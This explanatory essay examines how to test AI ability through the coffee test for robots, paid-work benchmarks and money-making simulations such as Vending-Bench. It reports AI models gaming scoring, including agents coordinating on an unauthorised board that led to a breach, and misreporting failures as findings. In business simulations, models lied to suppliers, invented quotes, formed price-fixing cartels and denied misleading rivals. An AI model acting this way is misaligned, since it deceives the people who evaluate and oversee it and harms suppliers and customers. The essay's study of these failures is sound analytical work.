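Apple's HALO scored higher than Helix 2.5, but on easier tasks. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports that HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 trials in six homes that nobody had scanned or mapped. The skills were walking to a named object, sitting on a chair, sidestepping through a half-open door, crawling under a table and pushing boxes. According to *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), on the Polish site Spider's Web, Apple's researchers taught HALO these skills in 1,000 computer-generated homes, with about 300 hours of simulated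 movement. HALO might well be able to reach a stranger's kitchen, but none of these skills involves picking up an object, such as a cup.

Physical Intelligence, Figure and Apple all tested their own systems. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Figure's evaluation was blind, which should have limited favouritism, but the company still chose the homes, the chores and the rules. Rivière and Denain are independent, but they reviewed published evidence instead of running the robots themselves.

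Independent trials are rare partly because they are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that testers need either a large simulation or real robots, and with real robots someone has to put everything back after each attempt. People also game shared tests. RoboArena relies on volunteer teams to compare pairs of robot control programs, and some of them often did not finish the comparisons they were assigned.

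### Ways round the coffee test

The simplest way to cheat is to have a person control the robot remotely. Rivière and Denain think a demonstration of the household robot Neo watering plants was probably not autonomous. They also report that Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots work on campuses and in offices, needed remote human control for many unusual cases.

A ban on teleoperation can be hard to enforce because a robot may need an internet connection to reach the model that controls it, and a person could operate the robot over the same connection. The robot should therefore do all its computing on board, as HALO does, or an independent observer should be able to inspect everything sent to it.

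A company could also seek out households with capsule machines. The test should include such homes, since capsule machines are ordinary equipment, but the testers should draw homes at random and publish separate results for each kind of coffee maker. Without separate results, a robot that succeeds with every capsule machine and fails with every stovetop pot might still have a respectable average.

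Mapping the home beforehand would help a robot in the way Google's maps helped its car. HALO and Helix 2.5 both worked without this kind of preparation, so banning it would now be reasonable. The choice of homes is more likely to be a problem. The writer for 极客公园 thought Figure's rentals still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. A show home has clear worktops and no half-empty bag of coffee behind the cereal. Someone independent should choose homes where people live, and the company should learn the address only when it delivers the robot.

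Publishing only the successful attempts is an older way to make a robot look more capable than it is. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the previous model unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run without human help. A film of one successful run does not show how many attempts failed before it. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) also reports that Figure had trained its earlier models on data from the places where they would work.

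Figure was much more open about Helix 2.5, since it published the failures as well. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), also posted four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a run in which four towels took more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so the video can't show every trial if it plays at normal speed. For a fair test, the company would have to announce the number of attempts in advance and release every recording.

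The hardest method to block is training a robot heavily on making coffee, now that robots learn from demonstrations and engineers no longer have to program each movement. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who designed a set of chores to be too hard for current robots, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the chores to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras, and he admitted he had "wildly underestimated" the method.

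According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of these tasks, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time. Teaching a robot one chore in one place therefore now takes little data, if the company can accept frequent failures. Preparing it for thousands of different kitchens takes more, but companies are already paying for such varied data. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people in more than 100 countries had downloaded the app for sending in recordings. By October, Fox writes, over 90,000 people were contributing each week, adding about 35 minutes of human activity every second.

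That is roughly 50,000 hours a day. If one minute in a thousand showed someone making coffee, Figure would receive about 50 hours of coffee-making daily, or more than 400 cups at seven minutes each. Figure would get this footage without planning for it, because people film what they normally do. 爱范儿 reports that none of the three chores in the trial made up more than 1.90% of the Index data, but 1.90% of that much material could still be a lot of practice.

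A robot trained in this way really could make coffee in a stranger's house, but a pass would no longer show that it learns easily, which was the reason for choosing coffee. One remedy is to allow the robot only a week of practice, as in Adams and colleagues' example of the child. However, checking this limit would require searching millions of recordings for examples of coffee-making. A better rule is to pick the chore at random from a long list after the company has finished training the model.

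The cost argument was therefore partly right. Companies seem to find it economical to build a general base and adapt it, and Helix 2.5 needed half as much chore-specific data as its predecessor for a comparable chore. But the version used in the home can still be a specialist. A model adapted to make coffee could pass the test even if the same company's bed-making model had never been trained to handle a cup.

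### How many homes are enough

Even an honest trial can mislead if it is too small. Under the three-home version that Gunz reported, a company with a mediocre robot could keep trying until the robot succeeded in three homes in a row.

| True success rate | Chance of three successes in three homes | Chance of 30 successes in 30 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (Helix 2.5 on its three chores) | 18% | Almost none |
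| 80% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 74% |

Testing in thirty homes is much better, but a robot that fails in 9.5% of homes would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all thirty (0.905³⁰), so a perfect score could not rule out that failure rate at the usual 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that a robot succeeds in at least 99% of homes would take 299 homes without a failure.

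The number of homes matters more than the number of attempts. Figure ran 420 trials in 30 homes. If each trial were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about 5 percentage points either way. But a low bed or a dark living room could spoil every attempt in one home. In the extreme case, where every attempt in a home had the same result, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the margin would be about 18 points. The real margin is probably between the two, so testers would learn more from one attempt in each of 420 homes.

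Long chores are also harder than their separate steps suggest. If every toy had the same chance of ending up in the basket, Figure's 40% success rate for a whole room would mean a success rate of about 94% for each of 14 toys. If making coffee has ten steps that can go wrong, a robot that completes each step 94% of the time would make a cup in only 54% of kitchens. To reach 90%, it would have to complete each step about 99% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes.

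Helix 2.5 can sometimes recover from a failed attempt. 智东西 reports that it missed the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again. For making coffee, this ability probably matters more than a better first grasp, unless the first attempt spills the milk.

### The thinking and the handling

A robot that fails to make coffee may have misunderstood the kitchen or may have handled the objects badly. One way to find out which is to have a person carry out the AI's directions. In the December 2025 experiment, which did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model made three serious mistakes. People who repeated the experiment in their own kitchens with other models have reported very mixed results.

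Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed the chore without any real error. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six minutes, and its only clear mistake was sending the kettle to the tap with its lid closed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed badly. In one of these attempts, the model suggested telling the owner that the espresso machine was broken, although the model had been pointing to the wrong button all along.

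These were single attempts in different kitchens, and GPT-5.5's kitchen was right beside the front door. The attempts also lack a human comparison, and a person giving directions from a few photographs would make mistakes too. Still, the better results suggest that some models can already do most of the thinking that the chore requires.

Language models may not have to control a robot's arms directly. Anthropic found that they handle objects far better when they supervise a separate program trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Even with the best supervisors, this combination did slightly worse overall than the program alone, because the models sometimes interfered when they should not have. But the strongest models already helped on tasks the program could not do by itself.

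Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is probably one of those tasks. A program trained on movements may pour well but not realise that the percolator has no lid. In late 2026, physical handling seems to be the greater obstacle, because some models succeeded when a person did the handling for them, while robots with extensive training still failed at many simpler chores. A failed coffee test is therefore weak evidence that an AI cannot reason about kitchens.

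### The order of difficulty

In 2013, Muehlhauser ranked the coffee test as harder than the Turing test but easier than earning a university degree or passing the employment test. He was right that machines would succeed at conversation before they could make coffee, although he had in mind a harder version of the Turing test than the ones machines have passed. As MIRI describes it, a program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation while also interpreting sound and pictures. In the passes that Jones and Bergen reported, the conversations were typed and lasted five or fifteen minutes.

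No robot has earned a degree by attending classes as a student either, so the next comparison remains unsettled. But Muehlhauser's order looks even more doubtful after HALO. For many subjects, a student's physical tasks are mainly getting to a room and sitting down, and HALO can already find a chair and sit on it in an unfamiliar building. A chemistry degree with laboratory work would require more physical skill.

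It is safer to infer that a machine can do the chore from a pass on the employment test than the other way around, since a machine that could do every job would also be able to make coffee. A high partial score doesn't support that inference, because a machine could do ten desk jobs out of 22 and be unable to lift a kettle.

The coffee test is a poor measure of overall AI progress because machines have not developed abilities in the same order as people. People learn to make coffee years before they can earn a degree, so Muehlhauser's guess was natural. If machines had followed that order, one that could not make coffee would still be far from more advanced abilities.

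### What a pass would show

A robot that met the full 2012 protocol would have to talk to a stranger, find its way around, operate an unfamiliar machine and carry a hot drink without an accident. This would be a great advance on anything in the trials so far and good evidence that the robot could do useful work in homes. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at about $20,000.

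Success at one household chore would be weak evidence of general ability. Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on recordings of human behaviour, whereas its predecessor started from a model that already understood language and images. A machine can apparently learn to tidy strangers' living rooms without that wider knowledge. Such a machine might pass Goertzel's short version of the coffee test even if it couldn't follow simple conversation, because that version has no householder to talk to.

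With the same pretraining, Helix 2.5 made 67% of the beds but tidied only 40% of the living rooms. Part of the difference may come from the number of toys, since each was another chance to fail. Even so, someone who had seen only the bed-making would have overestimated how well it tidied.

In a convincing trial, a robot could try to make coffee once in each of 100 occupied homes, with a pass mark of at least 90 successes. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would reach that mark about 99% of the time, while one with a rate of 80% would do so less than 1% of the time. The robot would also attempt a second chore in each home, such as changing a vacuum cleaner bag or packing a lunch, chosen from several dozen after its training had ended.

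If the robot made coffee in 93 homes but managed the other chore in only 20, its success would mostly reflect preparation for coffee. If the two scores were close, Adams and colleagues would be right that being able to make coffee indicates an ability to learn housework. People should also attempt both chores in the same homes, because it is not obvious how often a human stranger would fail to find the filters.

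## Is completing paid tasks the same as doing a job?

Nobody has run Nilsson's employment test in full. Researchers have built benchmarks from work that people do for money, such as designing a ring or preparing a tax return. These benchmarks are partial employment tests because they cover only work done at a computer and score separate tasks, while Nilsson asked about whole jobs. AI systems have improved very quickly on some of these benchmarks since 2025, so how much of a job the tasks leave out now matters much more.

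### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork, kept the 43 that suited a standard test, and recruited 358 experienced freelancers to supply samples of past work. After several rounds of checking, 23 categories remained.

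Each project consists of a brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, a tree-care company wants a one-minute animated advertisement to fit a voiceover. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, open-ended contracts, and anything that needs a team or a conversation with the client. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as moving a website up the search rankings. They excluded most legal work for privacy reasons. They dropped content writing because AI could already do much of it, which lowers the scores. Leaving out work that involves clients or colleagues probably raises them.

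Including the excluded categories could change the score a lot. Suppose every Upwork category counts equally and an AI completes 41.3% of the work in the 23 categories tested. Its overall score would be 15% if it could do none of the work in the other categories and 79% if it could do all of it.

Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's. They have about 20 minutes to read the brief, open the files and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They give it a 1 if the client would reject it, a 2 if it is acceptable and satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a 3 if it is also better overall. Each project's score is decided by a majority of three evaluators. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get a 2 or a 3, so matching the professional counts as a success.

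When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (6 of 240 projects). Many failures were basic. About 36% of the results were incomplete, and some agents made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

By summer 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% in July. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the 16.1% covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of 240 projects, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

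Part of the rise to 15.8% came from a better setup. At launch, no agent used more than $30 of computing on a project, and the average was $2.34. For the summer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would, so the first agent could revise it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what AI can do. But the setup can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same help apart from the larger budget and reached only 6.3% and 8.3%.

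The automation rate counts a cheap logo the same as a building design that costs thousands of dollars, so Mazeika and colleagues also add up the prices of the completed projects. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This is about half its automation rate, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and property managers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover only what someone can do at a computer, so the nursing tasks involve paperwork rather than patient care.

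Experts from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or the two were about as good. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI won or drew. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but it left GDPval out of its launch materials for Astra.

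GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on 38.8% of tasks in one test of real work, but completed 1.7% of projects in another test a month later.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | A self-contained task with full instructions | A whole freelance project |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical results | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, audio, building plans |
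| Do the judges know which work is the AI's? | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Mazeika and colleagues say the difference arises because GDPval tests tasks common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration. An AI that does these well can help a worker without being able to finish a project alone. A bathroom design, for example, may need a floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures, all showing the same room. If a project had four parts and GPT-5 matched a professional on 38.8% of them, it would do so on all four about 2% of the time, which is close to its actual score.

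But the same calculation gives 52% for GPT-5.5, which completed only 6.3% of projects, so the number of parts can't be the whole explanation. The length of the projects can't fully explain the low rate either, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer. Models finished some long digital art and coding projects in minutes but could not transcribe music or test a real-time game.

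The kind of work probably explains most of the remaining gap. The freelance projects involve many things that an agent has to look at or listen to in order to check, and models were much worse at this than at checking text. The judges also knew which version was the AI's, which may have lowered the scores a little, although a file that won't open fails however it is judged.

Even the freelance projects are more clearly specified than most work, because Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project. A test of a whole job could therefore produce a number different from both.

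### A price for each task, and marks for unfinished work

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further than either benchmark in pricing the work. A team at the Chinese technology company Baidu assembled 100 office tasks, such as editing a presentation, and recorded how long each one took people. For the price of a task, they used the amount an office worker had named, or combined expert estimates if no worker had named one. The average task was worth $6.86 and took 2.32 hours, or about $3 an hour.

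When each task has a price, an evaluator can see whether a model does the valuable tasks or only the cheap ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the model with the highest average score did not necessarily do best on the most valuable tasks.

People scored only 27.79 under the same strict marking as the models. The best model scored 17.91, about 64% of the human score, and was much cheaper and faster. The tests covered five Chinese models and none of the leading American ones, so the results probably understate what the best AI could do in July 2026.

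However, a score of 64% of the human level does not mean that the machine can do 64% of the work. Most employers have little use for a spreadsheet that is two-thirds right if someone else has to find the errors. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77.4% of the marks but passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

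Epoch AI tested this on its own employees' work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes one Epoch researcher's earlier attempt to hand his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) covered a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Every piece of their work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

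The models did better when the task was clearly defined. Epoch had already removed one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 studied many examples and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. When Hong repeated the exercise in November, even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general capability, fell short of the employee standard.

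Some daily users of these models are more impressed. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra, tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, and concluded that it belonged to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Such a claim is easiest to believe about software, because an agent can run its own code to see whether it works. But briefly trying a model on many tasks is different from employing it.

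Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, also distinguishes completing tasks from doing a job. He thinks Fable 5.2 is almost an AGI if the term means matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### What a job has that a task lacks

Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, call the missing part organisational difficulty. In their example, an employee has to work out the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and several former employees. Some sources may contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential.

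One study examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 (23%) were presented as covering any of six organisational features of work, such as who has which information and who may make decisions. Two of its authors work at Mercor, which makes tests and training data for AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps in existing benchmarks. But the exclusions in the Remote Labor Index support their argument.

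#### Finding out what is wanted

Clients and managers often don't know exactly what they want until somebody asks. The launch version of the Remote Labor Index told agents not to ask questions, which was fair because the briefs were complete. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions so that it had to work out some of the context.

More recent tests require agents to find problems or tasks on their own. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which the agent has to notice problems that the client may have overlooked. The best model passed only 10.8% of its attempts. *AutoBuddy* (2026) gives the agent access to a simulated employee's mail, chat, calendar and files, and the agent has to work out which tasks need doing. OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps and asks focused questions when instructions are unclear,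 which would help with this kind of work.

#### Months of context

An employee who has been with a company for a year knows why last spring's plan failed and which customer always pays late. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that earlier workplace benchmarks lacked this kind of history. Some simulate a company with chat tools and colleagues but reset it for each task, so nothing the agent does in one task affects the next. The newer *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a simulation of six months in an office. That is the right length, but a simulated office contains only the history that its designers or a language model invented.

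#### Colleagues and a changing day

The benchmarks that Barres and colleagues examined included almost no work with coworkers. The best evidence comes from simulated workdays. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models over nine-hour days in which responsibilities changed and the agents had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed less than 20%.

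If daily results were independent, a worker who succeeded on 69.6% of days would get through a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time. Human employees have bad days too, so the figure is hard to interpret without a human score on the same days. But the large gap between Fable 5.2 and most other models suggests that this ability is improving quickly among the best models.

#### Responsibility for errors

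A worker should notice, admit and correct their own mistakes. Hong and colleagues describe one experiment in which Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added the second agent as a critic.

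Responsibility also has a legal side. A machine can't lose its licence or be sued, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Someone may therefore have to sign a tax return even if an AI prepared it perfectly. Under Nilsson's rule that only capability matters, the need for a signature should not count against the machine, but an inability to check and correct its own work should.

#### Learning on the job

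New employees are often slow for the first month and useful by the third. Few benchmarks of paid work can measure this kind of improvement, because the agent usually starts each task with no memory of the last one. Astra scored much lower on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when it could carry forward only its own notes, which suggests that memory matters a great deal. But a puzzle game is much shorter than a probationary period, and nobody appears to have measured how much an AI improves over several months in one job.

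#### Being hired

The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. Clients could look at that record before choosing them, but the AI agents received the projects automatically. To win work, freelancers have to judge what they are good at, set a price and build a reputation.

*Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets*, a paper from December 2025, describes a simulated gig economy in which AI agents compete for jobs and develop their skills. Agents prompted to assess their own abilities, consider their rivals and plan ahead adapted better when the market changed. In some simulations, a few agents quickly took most of the work and prices fell. The paper shows that language models can compete sensibly for work under simple rules, but it is weak evidence that a real employer would hire one, because the employers were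 simulated too.

Being hired is one of the less important of these features for the employment test, because it depends partly on prejudice and habit, and an owner can assign a machine to a position without hiring it. Finding out what is wanted and learning from mistakes are much more important, because a worker who couldn't do either would need a supervisor to do part of the job.

### Ways of gaming an employment test

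The easiest way to get a high score is to choose easy tasks, which can happen unintentionally because tasks that are easy to grade are often easier to do. Zhou and colleagues kept 100 of 1,715 proposed tasks. They removed unclear tasks and subjective requirements, which are common in real offices. Benchmark designers also remove tasks that AI already does well, as happened with content writing and Epoch's chart, and this lowers the score.

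Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. They deliberately chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. That is sensible for comparing expensive models, but it can't show what fraction of jobs a machine can do. For an employment test, someone independent should draw work at random from everything that employers in a field commission. The testers should also report, alongside the score, how much of that work they had to exclude.

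A developer can also train a model on the test itself. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by keeping 230 of their 240 projects private. Zhou and colleagues instead published all their tasks and the code that marks them. This makes it easier for other researchers to check their work, but it also lets anyone train a model to satisfy the code.

Keeping the test projects secret is only a partial safeguard, because a developer can still buy thousands of similar ones, so Chollet's objection to bought skill applies again. The testers should collect new projects for every round, including some from categories not used in earlier rounds. This would also keep the test up to date. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork, finds that the services clients ask for are already changing.

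A subtler method is to please the grader. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture would have been pleased. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate that human evaluators found.

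Agents may also look for weaknesses in the scoring. Barres and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to game how they were scored. This led to a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is also good evidence that agents can work together.

The safeguard is to have experts open the original files in professional software and use the work as a client would. In the launch study, evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours. That was enough when most of the AI's failures were obvious and there were so few successes that Mazeika and colleagues could recheck them all. They expected evaluation to take longer as the work improved. With about 99 successes to check, evaluators are more likely to miss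 a hidden error in a short inspection, so the later scores need more careful judging than the early ones did.

Hidden human labour can make an agent seem better at office work than it is, just as hidden teleoperation can for a robot. A person could correct the work before submission, run the agent ten times and submit the best result, or write instructions that include the solution to the hardest part. In a long trial, an engineer might restart the agent whenever it gets stuck. The testers should control the computer on which the agent runs, allow one submission per task and record everything people send to the agent. They should also count the hours people spend supervising it. If a machine does 30 hours of work a week but needs 10 hours of supervision, it saves only 20 hours.

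### A placement of several months

The most convincing test would be to give an AI a job for six months and have the employer judge its work without knowing which worker was the AI. GDPval already uses blind judging for single tasks, and a job placement would also test how well the AI uses context, works with colleagues and learns.

Hiding which worker is a machine is difficult over six months. If nobody in the company may know, the machine has to invent a personal life and imitate human typing speed, and the test becomes a long Turing test, open to the same objection that it rewards deception. It would also require deceiving every colleague. A better design would let the colleagues know and blind only the assessor, someone outside the team who would receive the work, corrections, complaints and customers' results with the names removed and decide whether to keep each worker. Colleagues'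 opinions would be useful but should be reported separately, since colleagues may dislike working with a machine or be too impressed by one.

The trial would also need many positions. Suppose an employer fills 20 with people and 20 with AI agents, and after six months the assessor would keep 16 of the people and 10 of the agents. The gap is 30 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 28 points either way, so a trial of this size could detect only a very large difference. The positions should also come from several occupations, because a trial of customer service jobs alone would show very little about the fraction of jobs that AI can do.

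Nobody appears to have published a trial like this by early December 2026. Epoch AI used the closest standard, judging AI on Epoch's own work by the requirements it sets for employees, but it tested separate tasks. OfficeTown matches the length of such a trial and ORGWorld includes the changing responsibilities, but both are simulations. Companies are starting to use products such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, which Barres and colleagues describe as an AI colleague. Some of them may soon have the records needed for a proper comparison, if they also keep the same records for people doing similar work.

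## Does making money show ability?

An AI passes Suleyman's test by making enough money, but it can make money without doing good work, most simply by being lucky.

### An agent that only gambles

Suppose an agent takes its $100,000 to a perfectly fair gambling table, where no bet gains or loses money on average. It keeps betting until it has either $1 million or nothing, and it never stakes more than it needs to reach exactly $1 million. Its chance of success follows in three steps:

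1. Every bet is fair, so over many attempts the agent's average final balance is still $100,000.
2. Each attempt ends with $1 million or nothing. If the chance of success is p, the average final balance is p × $1 million.
3. These are the same average, so p × $1 million = $100,000, and p is one in ten.

The size and order of the bets do not change the chance of success. For example, an agent that stakes everything on each of three coin flips has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three and reaching $800,000. By the same reasoning, its chance of getting from there to $1 million is 80%, so its overall chance is 80% of one-eighth, which is again 10%.

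A real casino keeps a small share of each bet. This lowers the chance of success slightly for an agent that makes a few large bets, and almost to zero for one that makes thousands of small ones. Suleyman's original instruction rules out casinos because the money has to come from a retail platform, but an agent can also gamble in retail by spending its whole budget on a toy that might become this winter's craze.

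If ten agents gamble this way, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one passes is 65%. With 22 agents, the chance that at least one passes is 90%.

A single pass is therefore weak evidence of skill. A gambler has a one-in-ten chance of passing, so one pass can raise the odds that an agent is skilled by at most a factor of ten. Someone who had put those odds at 1 to 99 should now put them no higher than 10 to 99, or about a 9% chance. If the alternative to skill is that the owner secretly ran ten gamblers and reported only a winner, the factor is at most about 1.5.

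The pass mark also encourages gambling, because an agent that finishes with $900,000 fails, just like one that loses everything. An agent that has earned $500,000 by the last week could stake it all on a coin flip and pass half the time, so a pass can easily reflect both skill and luck.

Hackaday asks how often an AI would have to succeed, since people who have made $1 million often start new companies that fail. The table shows how many passes an AI would need for the gamblers to have less than a 1% chance of matching it.

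| Attempts | Passes needed | Chance that gamblers do as well | Chance for agents that pass 30% of the time | Chance for agents that pass 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 62% |
| 20 | 7 | 0.2% | 39% | 94% |
| 50 | 11 | 0.9% | 92% | Almost 100% |

Five passes in ten attempts would be convincing evidence against luck. But an agent that multiplied its money by ten in 30% of attempts would be remarkably good at running a shop, and a trial of ten attempts would usually fail to show this. Fifty attempts would be enough, but they would put $5 million at risk.

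These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If all fifty agents stock the same toy and it becomes a craze, fifty passes are little more evidence of ability than one. The agents should therefore start in different months and sell different products.

### Simulated businesses

No published trial with real money appears to come close to fifty attempts, but researchers can repeat a simulation for the cost of the computing. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Tasks like ordering crisps and setting a price are easy, so the simulation tested whether a model could keep doing them well for a long time. Performance often deteriorated over long runs.

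In the harder *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, says the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It negotiates by email with suppliers, some of whom quote absurd prices or send the wrong goods. Deliveries arrive late, and customers ask for refunds.

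Claude Opus 5 led the rankings in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. That is 22 times its starting balance of $500, while Suleyman's test requires only ten times. But a small sum is much easier to multiply. A vending machine on a busy corner might earn any competent owner $10,000 a year, which is twenty times $500 but only a tenth of the $100,000 that Suleyman's test starts with.

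Averaging five runs reduces the effect of luck, but the customers are also simulated, which is a greater weakness. Their purchases depend on the day, season, weather and price, and a model that discovers this pattern has learned much less than a shopkeeper needs to know about real customers.

Other researchers have since simulated larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending operations across different sites, lists benchmarks for an online shop, a supermarket and a group of shops that share a warehouse. It also points out that a final balance alone shows little about why an agent succeeded, and that some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. Tracing results in this way would help to separate skill from luck.

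Few of these results include a human score. Mini Amusement Parks, a simulator that Skyfall AI released in late 2025, is an exception. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that human players ran a park several times better than the leading language model agents of the time. Those models are now about a year old, so the gap has probably narrowed.

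### Lies and price-fixing

The simulations have also shown how some agents make their money. According to the unofficial site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by lying to a supplier. It said it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, when it had been buying from the supplier's competitors.

A cut of that size can matter more than good management. A shop that spends 60 cents of every dollar of sales on stock and keeps 5 cents as profit would keep 29 cents if its stock became 40% cheaper. Its profit would be nearly six times as large, even though it hadn't chosen better products or served customers faster.

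Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in this version. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

Opus 5 was no better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how it invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Over six runs, it refunded its customers a total of $8.54. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending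 competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

It is less clear whether agents succeed because of misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8, which also joined fewer cartels and earned less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Fable 5, lied about a competing quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

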